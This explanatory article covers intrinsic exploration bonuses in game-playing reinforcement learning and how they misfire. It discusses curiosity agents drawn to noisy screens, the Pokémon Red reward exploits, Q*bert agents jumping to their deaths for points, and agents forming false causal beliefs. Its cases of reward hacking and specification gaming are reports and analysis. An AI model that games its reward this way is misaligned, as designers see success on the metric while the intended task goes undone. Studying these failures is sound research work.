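# Intrinsic rewards that misfire in games: false beliefs about game mechanics and the proxies agents learn from them

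## What is an intrinsic reward, and how does a game-playing agent learn from it?

An intrinsic reward is a bonus that a learning program computes from its own experience, such as one for each screen image it failed to predict. Researchers use these bonuses in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They add them to game-playing programs because in many video games the score changes so rarely that an untrained program has almost nothing to learn from. The bonus often helps, but it can also reward something unimportant, such as a flash on the screen, and the program may then spend its time producing flashes. The program may also treat one of its own moves as the cause of a reward that would have arrived anyway.

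### From the screen to a policy

Researchers call the program the agent and the game it plays the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. In a video game, the observation is usually the picture on the screen and the action is a button press. The game also has a hidden state, which consists of all the positions, timers and counters in its memory, many of which never appear on the screen. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a maze in which the same image of a door could belong to many different places, each of which may require a different action. A common workaround is to give the agent several recent frames at once. These show movement but nothing that happened earlier, and a plain white frame doesn't show what caused it.

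The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. In most current game-playing agents the policy is a neural network that takes in the observation and puts out a probability for each button. Training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward over the long run, and the usual measure of "the long run" is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach rewards sooner.

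An agent cannot see its future rewards, so it learns to estimate them. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of the total future reward from a situation. Many agents keep a separate estimate for each action in each situation, and mostly take the action with the highest one. A standard way to learn the estimates is to correct each of them a little after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

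V(s) is the value of the situation the agent was in, s′ is the situation it moved to, r is the reward it got on the way, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose all the estimates start at zero, α is 0.5, and the agent gets a reward of 1 by chance. This raises the value of the situation just before the reward to 0.5. On the next pass along the same path, the value of the situation one step earlier rises to about 0.25, although no reward has followed it directly. Value spreads backwards in this way along whatever path the agent took. The rule uses only the order of events, and nothing in it checks whether the agent's action caused the reward.

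### Why researchers add a bonus

An agent can't start learning this way until it receives some reward. The simplest way to find one is to press buttons at random now and then, which works well enough in games with frequent points but fails almost completely in others. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained agents in a nine-room maze built from the shooting game Doom, where the only reward was 1 for finding a vest. Even a perfect player needs about 350 steps to reach the vest from the farthest room. Until an agent finds it, every action earns zero reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Their other test game was Super Mario Bros., where the agent picks from 14 actions and a long jump can require the same action 12 times in a row. An agent pressing buttons at random would produce a given run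 of 12 about once in 57 trillion attempts.

The standard hard case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Most published agents averaged close to zero points and had never seen most of those rooms when Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) took up the game in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. Their agent, which received a bonus for novelty, learned to get through 15 of the rooms within 50 million frames.

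The bonus enters by simple addition:

r = r_ext + β · r_int

The first term, r_ext, is the extrinsic reward, which the designer attaches to the task; in a game it is typically the score. The second, r_int, is the intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience. The number β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the extrinsic one. Everything above about returns and values now applies to the weighted sum, so an agent trained on it will give up points for novelty when the weighted bonus is large enough, which it often is. With γ at 0.99, for example, the vest in the Doom maze is worth only about 0.03 to an agent that starts 350 steps away, less than an immediate bonus of 0.05.

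There is no general rule for choosing β. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tuned it by hand for every combination of bonus and map in a set of small grid-world games, trying values from 1 down to 0.000001. For the same curiosity bonus, they chose 0.1 on one map and 0.000001 on another.

### Counting visits and measuring surprise

Bonuses for novelty come in two main forms. The older one counts. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s, the bonus is

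r_int = 1/√N(s)

The square root comes from statistics. Bellemare and colleagues explain that an agent's uncertainty about what happens in a situation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. The bonus is therefore proportional to how much the agent still has to learn.

Plain counting works poorly on a game screen because almost no frame recurs exactly. An enemy moving by one pixel or a clock advancing makes a new frame, so nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a "pseudo-count". They trained a model that assigns a probability to each frame, then measured how much that probability rose after training on the frame once more. A large rise means the frame was new to the model. If the probability is ρ before and ρ′ after, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). A frame whose probability rises from 0.020 to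 0.022 counts as if the agent had seen it about ten times. In Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side started near zero and grew with repetition, even though the cars were in different places each time. The drawback is that novelty depends on which frames the model treats as similar, so two frames that mean the same thing in the game can count as different because they look different.

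The other form of bonus pays for surprise, which means for being wrong about what comes next. In the version of Pathak and colleagues one network, the encoder, condenses what the agent sees into 288 numbers, its features. A second network takes the current features and the chosen action and predicts the features of the next frame. When that frame arrives, the bonus is the squared distance between prediction and fact:

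r_int = ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ(s′) stands for the actual features of the next frame and φ̂(s′) for the predicted ones. (Pathak and colleagues also multiply by a constant, which β can absorb.) The predicting network then trains on the same error, so it should do better next time.

The agent is rewarded for errors in predicting features rather than pixels because some changes in pixels are unpredictable. Their example is a tree in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will go, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would watch the leaves forever. They therefore trained the encoder, which produces the features, to guess from two successive frames which action the agent had taken in between. This training favors features that capture what the agent's actions affect over the movement of the leaves, which reveals nothing about the action.

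A small calculation shows how both bonuses fade. If a frame's two features are 0.6 and 0.8, and an agent that has never seen it predicts 0 for both, the squared distance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the predicting network closes half of the remaining gap each time it sees the frame, it predicts 0.3 and 0.4 at the second showing, and the squared distance falls to 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

| Showing of the frame | Count bonus | Prediction-error bonus |
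|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 3rd | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 4th | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 10th | 0.32 | less than 0.00001 |

The count bonus falls slowly on a fixed schedule, while the prediction-error bonus falls as fast as the network learns, which is very fast in this example. If the network could not learn to predict a frame, the prediction-error bonus for that frame would not fall to zero.

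A Quanta Magazine article on the Mario agent describes the same decline in the bonus. Pressing "down" does nothing in that game, so the agent soon learns to predict the result perfectly and stops earning a bonus for it. Pressing "up" can make Mario hop briefly, jump in a long arc or land on an obstacle. The agent keeps failing to predict which will happen, so it keeps earning the bonus and keeps jumping.

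Such a bonus is meant to fade, but this makes learning harder because the value function has to track a changing reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out that any exploration bonus brings this instability, and they continually rescaled the rewards to limit it. Under the update rule above, a high value that the agent learned while a frame was new outlasts the bonus and declines only as the agent returns to the frame and no longer receives the bonus.

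### What the bonus does to play

The evidence is mixed on whether a bonus guides an agent to its first points and then stops interfering. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm and gave each version 200 million frames of each Atari game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents with a bonus regularly reached 2,500 points, and the one with pseudo-counts 5,000, while an agent that explored only by random presses did poorly. But on a set of mostly easy games that they used as a check, the pseudo-count agent did worse than random exploration on every game but one, and the agents with prediction-error bonuses only matched it.

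Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale, in grid worlds. On a map where the agent must fetch a key to open a door, two of ten agents trained without a bonus never learned the task, and agents with a count bonus succeeded soonest. On the largest map of this kind, only agents with a count bonus learned anything. But on a map of four connected rooms, where agents could manage without a bonus, each of the three bonuses lowered the average score. The researchers suspect that the bonus distracted the agents from the goal. Agents trained with a bonus also spent their time in clearly different parts of the map from agents trained without one. Two agents trained without a bonus would presumably differ somewhat too, so the lower scores are firmer evidence.

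The formula helps explain these results. A bonus is part of what the agent is trained to maximise, so adding one can change which policy is best. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets a small reward each time it touches the ball might learn to tap it repeatedly instead of playing the match.

### A ship and a flash

In a hypothetical example, a player steers a ship that can blow itself up, and the screen sometimes flashes white. The flash is a display artefact that has no bearing on success in the game. An agent trained on this game repeatedly blows up its ship. The closest documented case is in Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever*, which reports that a curious agent sometimes died on purpose to see the "Game Over" screen. At least three different faults could explain why the agent in the example blows up its ship.

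(A) The explosion does cause the flash, and the flash does produce the bonus, because the agent sees white where it had predicted a ship among stars. If the flash gives a bonus of 1 the first time, β is 0.5, and flying on would bring 0.3 points, then blowing up is worth 0.5 and the agent is right to expect more from it than from flying on. The fault is in the reward, because the designer wanted progress but rewarded surprise. If the flash looks the same every time, the advantage should not last, since by the second showing in the table above the flash is worth 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.13. Training the encoder to guess actions may not help much here, because a flash that always follows the self-destruct button makes it easy to tell which button the agent pressed.

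(B) Something else causes the flash, but the agent attributes it to the explosion. Perhaps a timer in the hidden state triggers the flash, and in the first hours of training the ship happened to explode just before the timer ran out. The update rule then raised the value of pressing the button. The problem here is a false belief, where "belief" can mean just an expectation that shows in the agent's predictions, values or statements. Whether or not the bonus for the flash is sensible, the agent destroys its ship to get a flash that would have happened anyway.

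(C) The flash once accompanied real progress, and the agent keeps pursuing it after that link is broken. Suppose that in training the screen flashed whenever the ship cleared a level, and at no other time, and that the designer rewarded only cleared levels. An agent could do very well by learning to bring about flashes. In a new edition of the game, where any explosion lights up the screen, it may blow itself up for the flash without clearing the level. The reward was correct throughout, and the agent may predict the effect of its button perfectly, but it learned the wrong goal.

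The ship explodes over and over in all three cases, but each case needs a different fix. In case A, the designer has to change the reward. In case B, the reward can stay as it is, but the agent needs to see flashes when nothing has exploded. In case C, neither change would help, because the designer already rewarded the right thing and the agent is not mistaken about the button. The fix is to add the levels its training lacked, in which a flash comes without progress or progress comes without a flash.

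## Why would a curious agent seek a flashing screen, or its own death?

In case A, where the explosion causes the flash, the agent will keep blowing up its ship as long as the bonus makes this more rewarding than anything else it could do. How long this lasts depends on how quickly the flash stops being surprising and how much reward the agent loses by dying. Much of the evidence on both comes from agents whose only reward was surprise.

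### Surprise as the only reward

In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments with the prediction-error bonus as the only reward. The environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong in which one agent controls both paddles, two 3D mazes, and two simulated-robot tasks, moving an eight-jointed ant and juggling two balls with a paddle. The researchers recorded the game score only to measure how well the agents played.

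They also compared several ways of turning a frame into features. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Two other methods did well enough for the full set of Atari games. One was the encoder that learns to guess the agent's action, whose output the researchers call inverse-dynamics features. The other was a network with random weights that never trains at all. Agents with inverse-dynamics features collected more points than random button-pressing in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. (The appendix gives about 71% and 67% for most of the training period.)

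Random play is a weak baseline, but it is still odd that agents with no access to the score beat it so often. Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens because designers lay out their games so that players see new things as they progress. In Breakout, each brick the ball knocks out leaves a less familiar pattern, so an agent that seeks surprise keeps hitting bricks and scores points as a by-product. In Mario, new scenery lies further along the level, and with enough parallel training the agent discovered 11 levels.

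The agents pursue surprise even when it doesn't raise their score. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey they did worse than random play. OpenAI, where several of the researchers worked, said the agent in Pong tried to prolong the game against the built-in opponent instead of winning it. Its games grew longer while its score levelled off.

### What dying costs a curious agent

Most training set-ups signal when a game has ended, and the agent then counts all later rewards as zero. Burda and colleagues removed this signal because it reveals part of the task. With the signal, an agent that gets +1 for every step it stays alive will score well in Breakout without any curiosity, because it learns not to lose the ball. If the reward for every step were negative, the agent would try to end the game as fast as possible.

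*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves two results about an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and receives no reward after death. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. The prediction-error bonus is a squared distance, so it can't be negative. With the end-of-game signal in place, a curious agent would therefore have a reason to stay alive that is unrelated to what is interesting in the game.

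Without the signal, the game restarts and the agent goes on collecting bonuses in the new one. Death becomes "just another transition", as Burda and colleagues put it, and whether it is worthwhile is a matter of arithmetic. Let D be the bonus for the death itself, including the explosion and the Game Over screen, and suppose all this takes one step. The agent does better by dying when

D + γV(start) > V(here)

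where V(start) is the value of a fresh game and V(here) the value of playing on. The cost of dying is therefore V(here) − γV(start), which is the bonus the agent loses by going back to the beginning.

The size of this loss can vary, as a made-up example shows. Suppose γ is 0.99 and each step earns a reward of 0.05 in an unfamiliar part of the game and 0.01 in a familiar part. Suppose also that, once the start is familiar, the agent needs 200 steps to get from there back to something new.

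| Stage of training | Value of playing on | Value of a fresh game | Bonus needed to make dying worthwhile | Bonus needed if the end-of-game signal is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is new | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 5.00 |
| Only the start is familiar | 5.00 | 1.54 | 3.48 | 5.00 |
| Everything within reach is familiar | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

A Game Over screen might earn the agent a bonus of 1 the first time it appears. When only the start of the game is familiar, the agent should pass up the bonus, because dying would make it miss about 70 steps' worth of new sights. Early in training, when the start is as interesting as anything else, the agent loses almost nothing by restarting and should take the bonus. It should also take it late in training if it is stuck and can already predict everything around it.

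Neither temptation should last if the Game Over screen always looks the same. At the rate of fading assumed earlier, the fifth showing is worth only about 0.004, too little to attract even an agent with no better option. Burda and colleagues typically ran 128 copies of a game at once, so their agents would have seen the screen five times very quickly.

The two published accounts of the agents' behaviour can both be true. Burda and colleagues report that the agents avoided dying because death returned them to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, losing the last life brings back the full, uniform wall of bricks. This behaviour fits the middle row of the table. Quartz's report of agents dying on purpose fits the top or bottom row, but it doesn't name a game or give a count, and "on purpose" is hard to establish from watching an agent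 play. A better test would be to remove the Game Over screen, restart the game directly, and see whether the agent dies less often. On the present evidence, agents seem to usually avoid death and occasionally seek it.

A second paper by some of the same researchers, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), provides further evidence using a different bonus. One network has fixed random weights, and another learns to imitate its output on the frames the agent sees. The bonus is the imitation error, which is large for unfamiliar frames. The paper plots this bonus over a single game of Montezuma's Revenge in which the agent passed through 17 rooms. The bonus spiked on four occasions when the agent lost a life and on eight when it narrowly escaped an enemy. Death therefore still produced some bonus, even though the agent must have died many times before.

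An agent can collect the bonus for a narrow escape without having to restart, and some agents seem to have learned to do this. Once they had all the points they knew how to get, they often spent their time jumping back and forth over a moving skull, stepping between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and so make up little of the agent's experience.

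The distillation paper also supports the claim that the end-of-game signal makes a curious agent too cautious. Burda and colleagues imagine a player, Alice, who tries a risky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. She would hardly dare if a Game Over wiped out all her future reward, but in reality she would only have to replay the familiar part. When they trained agents on the bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge, agents whose returns continued past the Game Over found more rooms than agents whose returns stopped there, and one run found 21.

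OpenAI's team let the bonus carry on across games, but not the score. If points had carried on too, an agent could have found a reward near the start, got itself killed, and collected the reward again in an endless cycle. The team therefore kept two separate value estimates, counting future bonuses across games but future points only until the Game Over. OpenAI recounts that a programming error once made the score carry on as well, and that the team noticed only because the estimated value of the score looked "suspiciously periodic". OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent was killing itself for points at the time.

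### Flashes that stay surprising

This assumes that the flash or the Game Over screen looks the same every time. If it doesn't, the bonus may never fade. Burda and colleagues list several causes of prediction error. The network may have seen too few similar examples, which is the error an exploration bonus is meant to reward. The outcome may also be random, or the network may lack information it needs or be too simple to use it. More practice removes only the first kind of error.

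If the explosion turns the screen white half the time and black otherwise, with white counted as 1 and black as 0, the best prediction is 0.5. That prediction is always off by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however many explosions the agent has seen. In general, if white comes up with probability p, the average bonus never falls below p(1 − p). A timer in the game's hidden state would have the same effect if it decided the colour. The colour would not be random, but a network given only the last few frames could not distinguish it from a random one.

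In the middle row of the table above, the random flash's reward of 0.25 is far too small to make dying worthwhile, because the agent still has new places to explore and would have to replay the familiar start to get back to them. But those places become familiar in time, while the flash stays novel. The agent should end up in the bottom row, where a reward of only 0.01 is enough to make dying worthwhile and a random flash gives 25 times that.

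Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes noise that occurs whatever the agent does, like a television left on, from noise that the agent triggers, as with a remote control. The exploding ship is the second kind. An agent that can trigger the noise can collect its bonus repeatedly without waiting.

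Burda and colleagues built the thought experiment in a nine-room maze. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while those given a curiosity bonus as well typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-dynamics features, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz that an agent could sometimes stop watching, but only when its surroundings seemed more interesting than the next thing on the television.

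Inverse-dynamics features probably didn't help because the picture changes when the agent presses the channel button, so encoding the picture helps predict the agent's action. They may not help with the ship's flash for the same reason.

Burda and colleagues built a television because they had not seen the problem in their games, but it appeared soon afterwards in the experiments for the distillation paper. Some agents in those experiments received a bonus for failing to predict the next frame, and in Montezuma's Revenge they ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Crossing between rooms replaces nearly the whole picture. The controller sometimes repeated the previous button press instead of carrying out the new one, a common precaution against agents that memorise a fixed sequence of presses, so an agent at the edge of a room could not predict whether one more step would take it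 across. The agents rewarded for prediction errors averaged 400 points, against 2,497 for agents with no bonus and 8,152 for agents with the distillation bonus. Similar behaviour appeared in Pitfall! and Private Eye.

This is the closest match in an ordinary game to the ship and its flash. The agent had found an action that sometimes changed the whole screen, and it kept repeating that action even though this hurt its play. It was right about what the action did. The comparison with agents that had no bonus matters most here, because it shows that the bonus lowered the agents' scores.

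Researchers still test for the problem and find it. *CIG* (2026) describes test environments where a chosen action fills part of the screen with random content, so the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in OpenAI's distillation bonus, which OpenAI had called immune to the noisy-TV problem, when the random pixels are part of the networks' input. Hou and colleagues still describe reliable exploration near such noise as an open problem.

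### When the flashing helps

An agent drawn to a display artefact can still play well. OpenAI reports that the curious agent played Bowling better than agents trained directly on the score. The scoreboard flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict, and OpenAI thinks the agent learned to bowl strikes because it was attracted to the flashing.

This guess is plausible, but OpenAI reports no test of it, such as blacking out the scoreboard and retraining the agent. The comparison also somewhat favors the curious agent, because the other agents learned from a clipped score. Clipping normally caps each reward at 1, so a ten-point throw would have counted no more than a one-point throw, and those agents had little reason to aim for strikes.

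If the guess is right, the agent in Bowling and the ship in case A both seek a flashing screen. The Bowling agent does well because the flash follows good play in its game, but the bonus doesn't ensure this. A designer who looked only at the Bowling score would have no warning of what the same bonus could do in a game where the flash follows an explosion.

An agent can also produce a flashing screen without seeking it. In the two-player Pong of the 54-environment study, the rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the Atari emulator, which began cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agent's actions. Burda and colleagues treat this as a limit of the software. The agent had learned to keep the ball in play, and the changing colours were a side effect that made its policy collapse.

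### The water in Pokémon Red

A curious agent can also be distracted by an animation that is neither random nor dramatic. Pokémon Red is a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player explores a map, catches creatures and fights battles with them. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* describes an agent that the programmer Peter Whidden trained on the game. To encourage exploration, Whidden gave the agent a point whenever noticeably different pixels appeared on the screen. The agent then stood and watched the slight animation of the water. The bonus still got it across the first part of the map to the first major battle, against a character called Brock.

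Whidden next rewarded the agent for the combined level of the creatures it carried, so that it would stop running away from fights. On a visit to a Pokémon Center, the building where players heal their creatures, the agent put some of them into storage and lost a large amount of reward at once. After that it avoided the Centers, even when it needed healing, until he changed the reward again. Storing creatures did reduce the reward, but the agent behaved as if visiting the building caused the loss, which is closer to the false belief of case B.

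*Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-wrote, describes a later version that rewarded the agent for reaching new places instead of seeing new pictures. The agent received 0.005 for each map coordinate it had not yet visited in the current game, and it could see a small image marking where it had been. Animated water doesn't change the player's coordinates, so watching it earns no reward. Without the reward for new coordinates, the agent visited only about 35 of them and reached none of the researchers' milestones. But making that reward ten times larger reduced the share of games in which the agent beat Brock from 99% to 4%.

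Fixing the exploration reward did not stop agents from exploiting the others. Pleines and colleagues also rewarded the agent for restoring its creatures' health. Agents that started with Bulbasaur, a creature that can drain health from its opponent, learned to fight wild Zubats, which can drain it back. These fights were almost endless and kept producing healing rewards. The agents healed about 399 times per game, against 13 for the standard agent, and never reached the next city. When the researchers removed the healing reward, agents with Bulbasaur reached it in 26% of games. In other runs, agents fought near their home town and went back to the player's mother to be healed. The researchers warn that each further refinement of the reward risks creating new exploits.

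In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) ran into a similar problem in the opening minutes of the game. Their early agents paced between two tiles to collect a reward for movement, or pressed the same button repeatedly. They added small penalties for repetition, removed the Start and Select buttons, and gave the agent a picture of the tiles it had already visited. The share of games with obvious loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because they defined a loop by counting repeated positions and actions, which is nearly the same behavior they penalized.

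A separate comparison of agents with and without the picture of visited tiles is more informative. Adding the picture raised coverage of the first town from 12% of the tiles to 41%. However, the number of different positions visited per game rose only from 34 to 48, which is hard to reconcile with coverage more than tripling. The picture probably helped, but it is unclear how much.

### Dying for points in Q*bert

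An agent can also die deliberately without any bonus for surprise. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train agents on their scores in eight Atari games. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let each copy play, and combined the alterations that scored best. In Q*bert, where the player hops between platforms while enemies give chase, one of the resulting agents collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life but earned enough points for the enemy to gain a new one, and it kept repeating the cycle.

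The training set-up partly explains the jump. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let training games continue after the first death so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. If the games had ended there, the agent would never have received the extra life that made the jump worthwhile.

MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* called this "carefully planned suicide". But an evolution strategy keeps whatever scores well, so it can produce a jump this well timed even if the agent has no representation of a plan.

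Another Q*bert agent found a bug. After finishing the first level, it hopped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million points. The trick was unreliable, and the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why this happened in the game.

Together, these two agents reproduce everything an observer would see in the ship's case, since one dies repeatedly and the other makes the screen blink. The blinking itself earned no reward, and the deaths helped only because of the points that followed. Both agents were maximising the score as the game awarded it, so they are examples of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the reward as written while failing at what the designer meant. In case A, removing the surprise bonus would remove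 the ship's reason to explode. The Q*bert agents never had such a bonus, so to stop the jumps from raising the score, someone would have to change how the game awards points or lives.

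## How can an agent come to believe that self-destruction causes the flash when it does not?

In case B, the agent blows up its ship because it wrongly expects the explosion to cause the flash. Most game-playing agents can't store a sentence like "explosions cause flashes", so what counts as such a belief depends on how the agent is built.

### What a belief can be

An agent with only a value function has a number for each action. If the number is 0.5 for the self-destruct button and 0.1 for flying on, the agent expects 0.4 more reward from exploding. The numbers don't show which event the agent expects to bring that reward. If flashes are the only source of reward, the numbers amount to a belief about flashes. But if the game also awards points for explosions, nobody can tell from the numbers whether the agent is wrong about the flashes or about the points.

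A researcher can tell more clearly what an agent believes from its world model, its learned or stated account of how its actions change the game. The prediction network in the curious agents of the Doom maze is a simple world model. A researcher can give such a network the same frame twice, once with the self-destruct button and once with another button, and see whether it predicts a white screen only for the self-destruct button. This test shows what the agent expects, regardless of the reward it attaches to that outcome.

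An agent built on a language model can also state its beliefs, but its actions may not match what it says. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. They also asked the model about its situation. In three failures, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen, yet chose that direction anyway. The questions went to a separate run of the model, so the run that was playing may not have had this knowledge when it chose. Still, an agent playing the ship game could say that the flash is decorative and keep destroying its ship to see it.

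These agents also acquire beliefs differently. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) argues that most learning in current AI, including game-playing agents, happens through gradual correction of errors, and contrasts this with the older view that learning means forming hypotheses and testing them against evidence. A value function comes to encode a false belief through many small corrections, whereas an agent that states hypotheses can adopt a false one after a single flash and may drop it after a single good experiment.

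### Forcing the button

The test for a false causal belief is the same in each case: force the action and see whether the expected effect follows. An experimenter picks moments at random during play, presses self-destruct whatever the policy would have chosen, and counts the flashes. The experimenter then does the same with another button. The standard notation for the first rate is

P(flash | do(self-destruct))

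where "do" marks an action that someone imposes from outside. Without the "do", P(flash | self-destruct) is the share of explosions that a flash follows when the player chooses when to explode. The two can differ because a player's choice may carry information about the moment.

Games suit this test well because an emulator can usually save its state, so the experimenter can return to the same moment and press a different button. If the true flash rate is 22%, 200 forced explosions will usually give an estimate within 6 percentage points of it. If the agent expects many more flashes from self-destruct than from the other button, and the forced presses show no difference, its belief is false. For an agent with only a value function, the experimenter compares rewards instead of flashes.

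### Coincidence

The simplest cause of the false belief is bad luck with a small sample. Suppose the screen flashes with probability 0.1 whichever action the agent takes. The agent has 18 actions, as many as the Atari joystick and button allow, and tries each five times.

If an agent tries an action five times, the chance of seeing no flash is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the chance of seeing exactly one is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.33. That leaves a chance of about 0.08 of seeing two or more. Two flashes in five tries is a rate of 0.4, four times the true rate of 0.1. With 18 actions, the chance that at least one shows two or more flashes is 1 − 0.92¹⁸, or about 0.78.

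So an agent that has tried every action five times will probably overrate at least one of them. That action will be self-destruction only about 8% of the time, but an observer who watches many agents in many games is more likely to notice an agent that keeps blowing itself up than one that keeps turning left.

### A hidden common cause

More data would cure a coincidence, but it does not cure a confounder, a hidden common cause that makes two events occur together although neither causes the other. Suppose the ship's energy is low 20% of the time and the agent cannot see the energy level. The screen flashes with probability 0.9 when energy is low and 0.05 otherwise. The ship self-destructs with probability 0.5 when energy is low and 0.05 otherwise. The explosion has no effect on the flash. On average, 1,000 moments of play would look like this:

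| | Explosions | Flashes after them | Moments without an explosion | Flashes in those moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low energy (200 moments) | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Normal energy (800 moments) | 40 | 2 | 760 | 38 |
| All moments | 140 | 92 (66%) | 860 | 128 (15%) |

A spectator who sees a ship explode is right to expect a flash, because most explosions happen when energy is low. It would be a mistake to conclude that pressing the self-destruct button makes a flash more likely. If someone forced an explosion at all 1,000 moments, the screen would flash 180 times at low energy and 40 times at normal energy, which is 22% overall. Forcing any other button would also give 22%, because at either energy level flashes are equally common with and without an explosion, as the rows of the table show.

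An agent's choices depend only on what it observes and on chance, so an agent that can't see the energy level explodes equally often at low and normal energy among moments that look the same to it. If its predictions use all the information that its choices use, it will learn the forced rate from its own play. In the table, however, the explosion rate is ten times as high when energy is low. Either the agent learned from recordings of a player who could see the energy level, or its policy responds to some clue, such as a sluggish ship, that its predictions leave out.

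Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Shaking the foundations* with a model that learns from recordings of an expert. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so in the recordings the chosen box always contains the prize. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, so its real chance of finding it is one half. But if it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain of the prize as soon as it picks a box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model takes its own action as evidence about the world.

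In the ship's case, 100 of the 140 recorded explosions happened at low energy. A model trained on those recordings would press the button, infer from its own press that energy was probably low (a 71% chance), and therefore predict a flash. To avoid this error, a model has to treat its own actions as interventions, which are evidence only about what follows from them. Ortega and colleagues add that ordinary reinforcement learning already does so, since it does not treat the agent's action as a clue to the hidden state. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) finds that a model can learn the rules of the game from recordings, which takes most of the data, and that a little further training under the conditions in which it will act then removes the delusion.

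### Credit for whatever came last

An agent can also credit the wrong action because the real cause lies further back in time. The earlier update rule passes value back one step at a time. Many agents speed this up with eligibility traces, which let a single reward update the values of all recent situations at once. Each situation gets a trace when the agent visits it, and the trace is multiplied by γλ at every step. A surprising reward then changes each situation's value in proportion to its remaining trace. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the credit reaches.

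Suppose flying through a gate starts a hidden countdown that produces a flash 20 steps later, and the ship happens to explode one step before the flash. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, each trace shrinks to 0.891 of its size at each step. When the flash comes, the trace from the explosion is 0.89 and the trace from the gate is 0.10, so the explosion gets about nine times as much credit as the gate even though it did not cause the flash.

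Researchers call this way of sharing out credit the recency heuristic. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Daley, Machado and White, 2024) nevertheless proves that methods that follow it converge to the correct values. The paper also gives an example with two situations and no rewards in which a method that delays credit by one step almost always diverges. Recency gives the explosion too much credit on one occasion, but each of the many explosions without a flash lowers the value again. The proof applies to an agent that sees the full state of the game and keeps a separate value for each state. An agent doesn't meet the first condition if the screen doesn't show the countdown, or the second if it uses a neural network.

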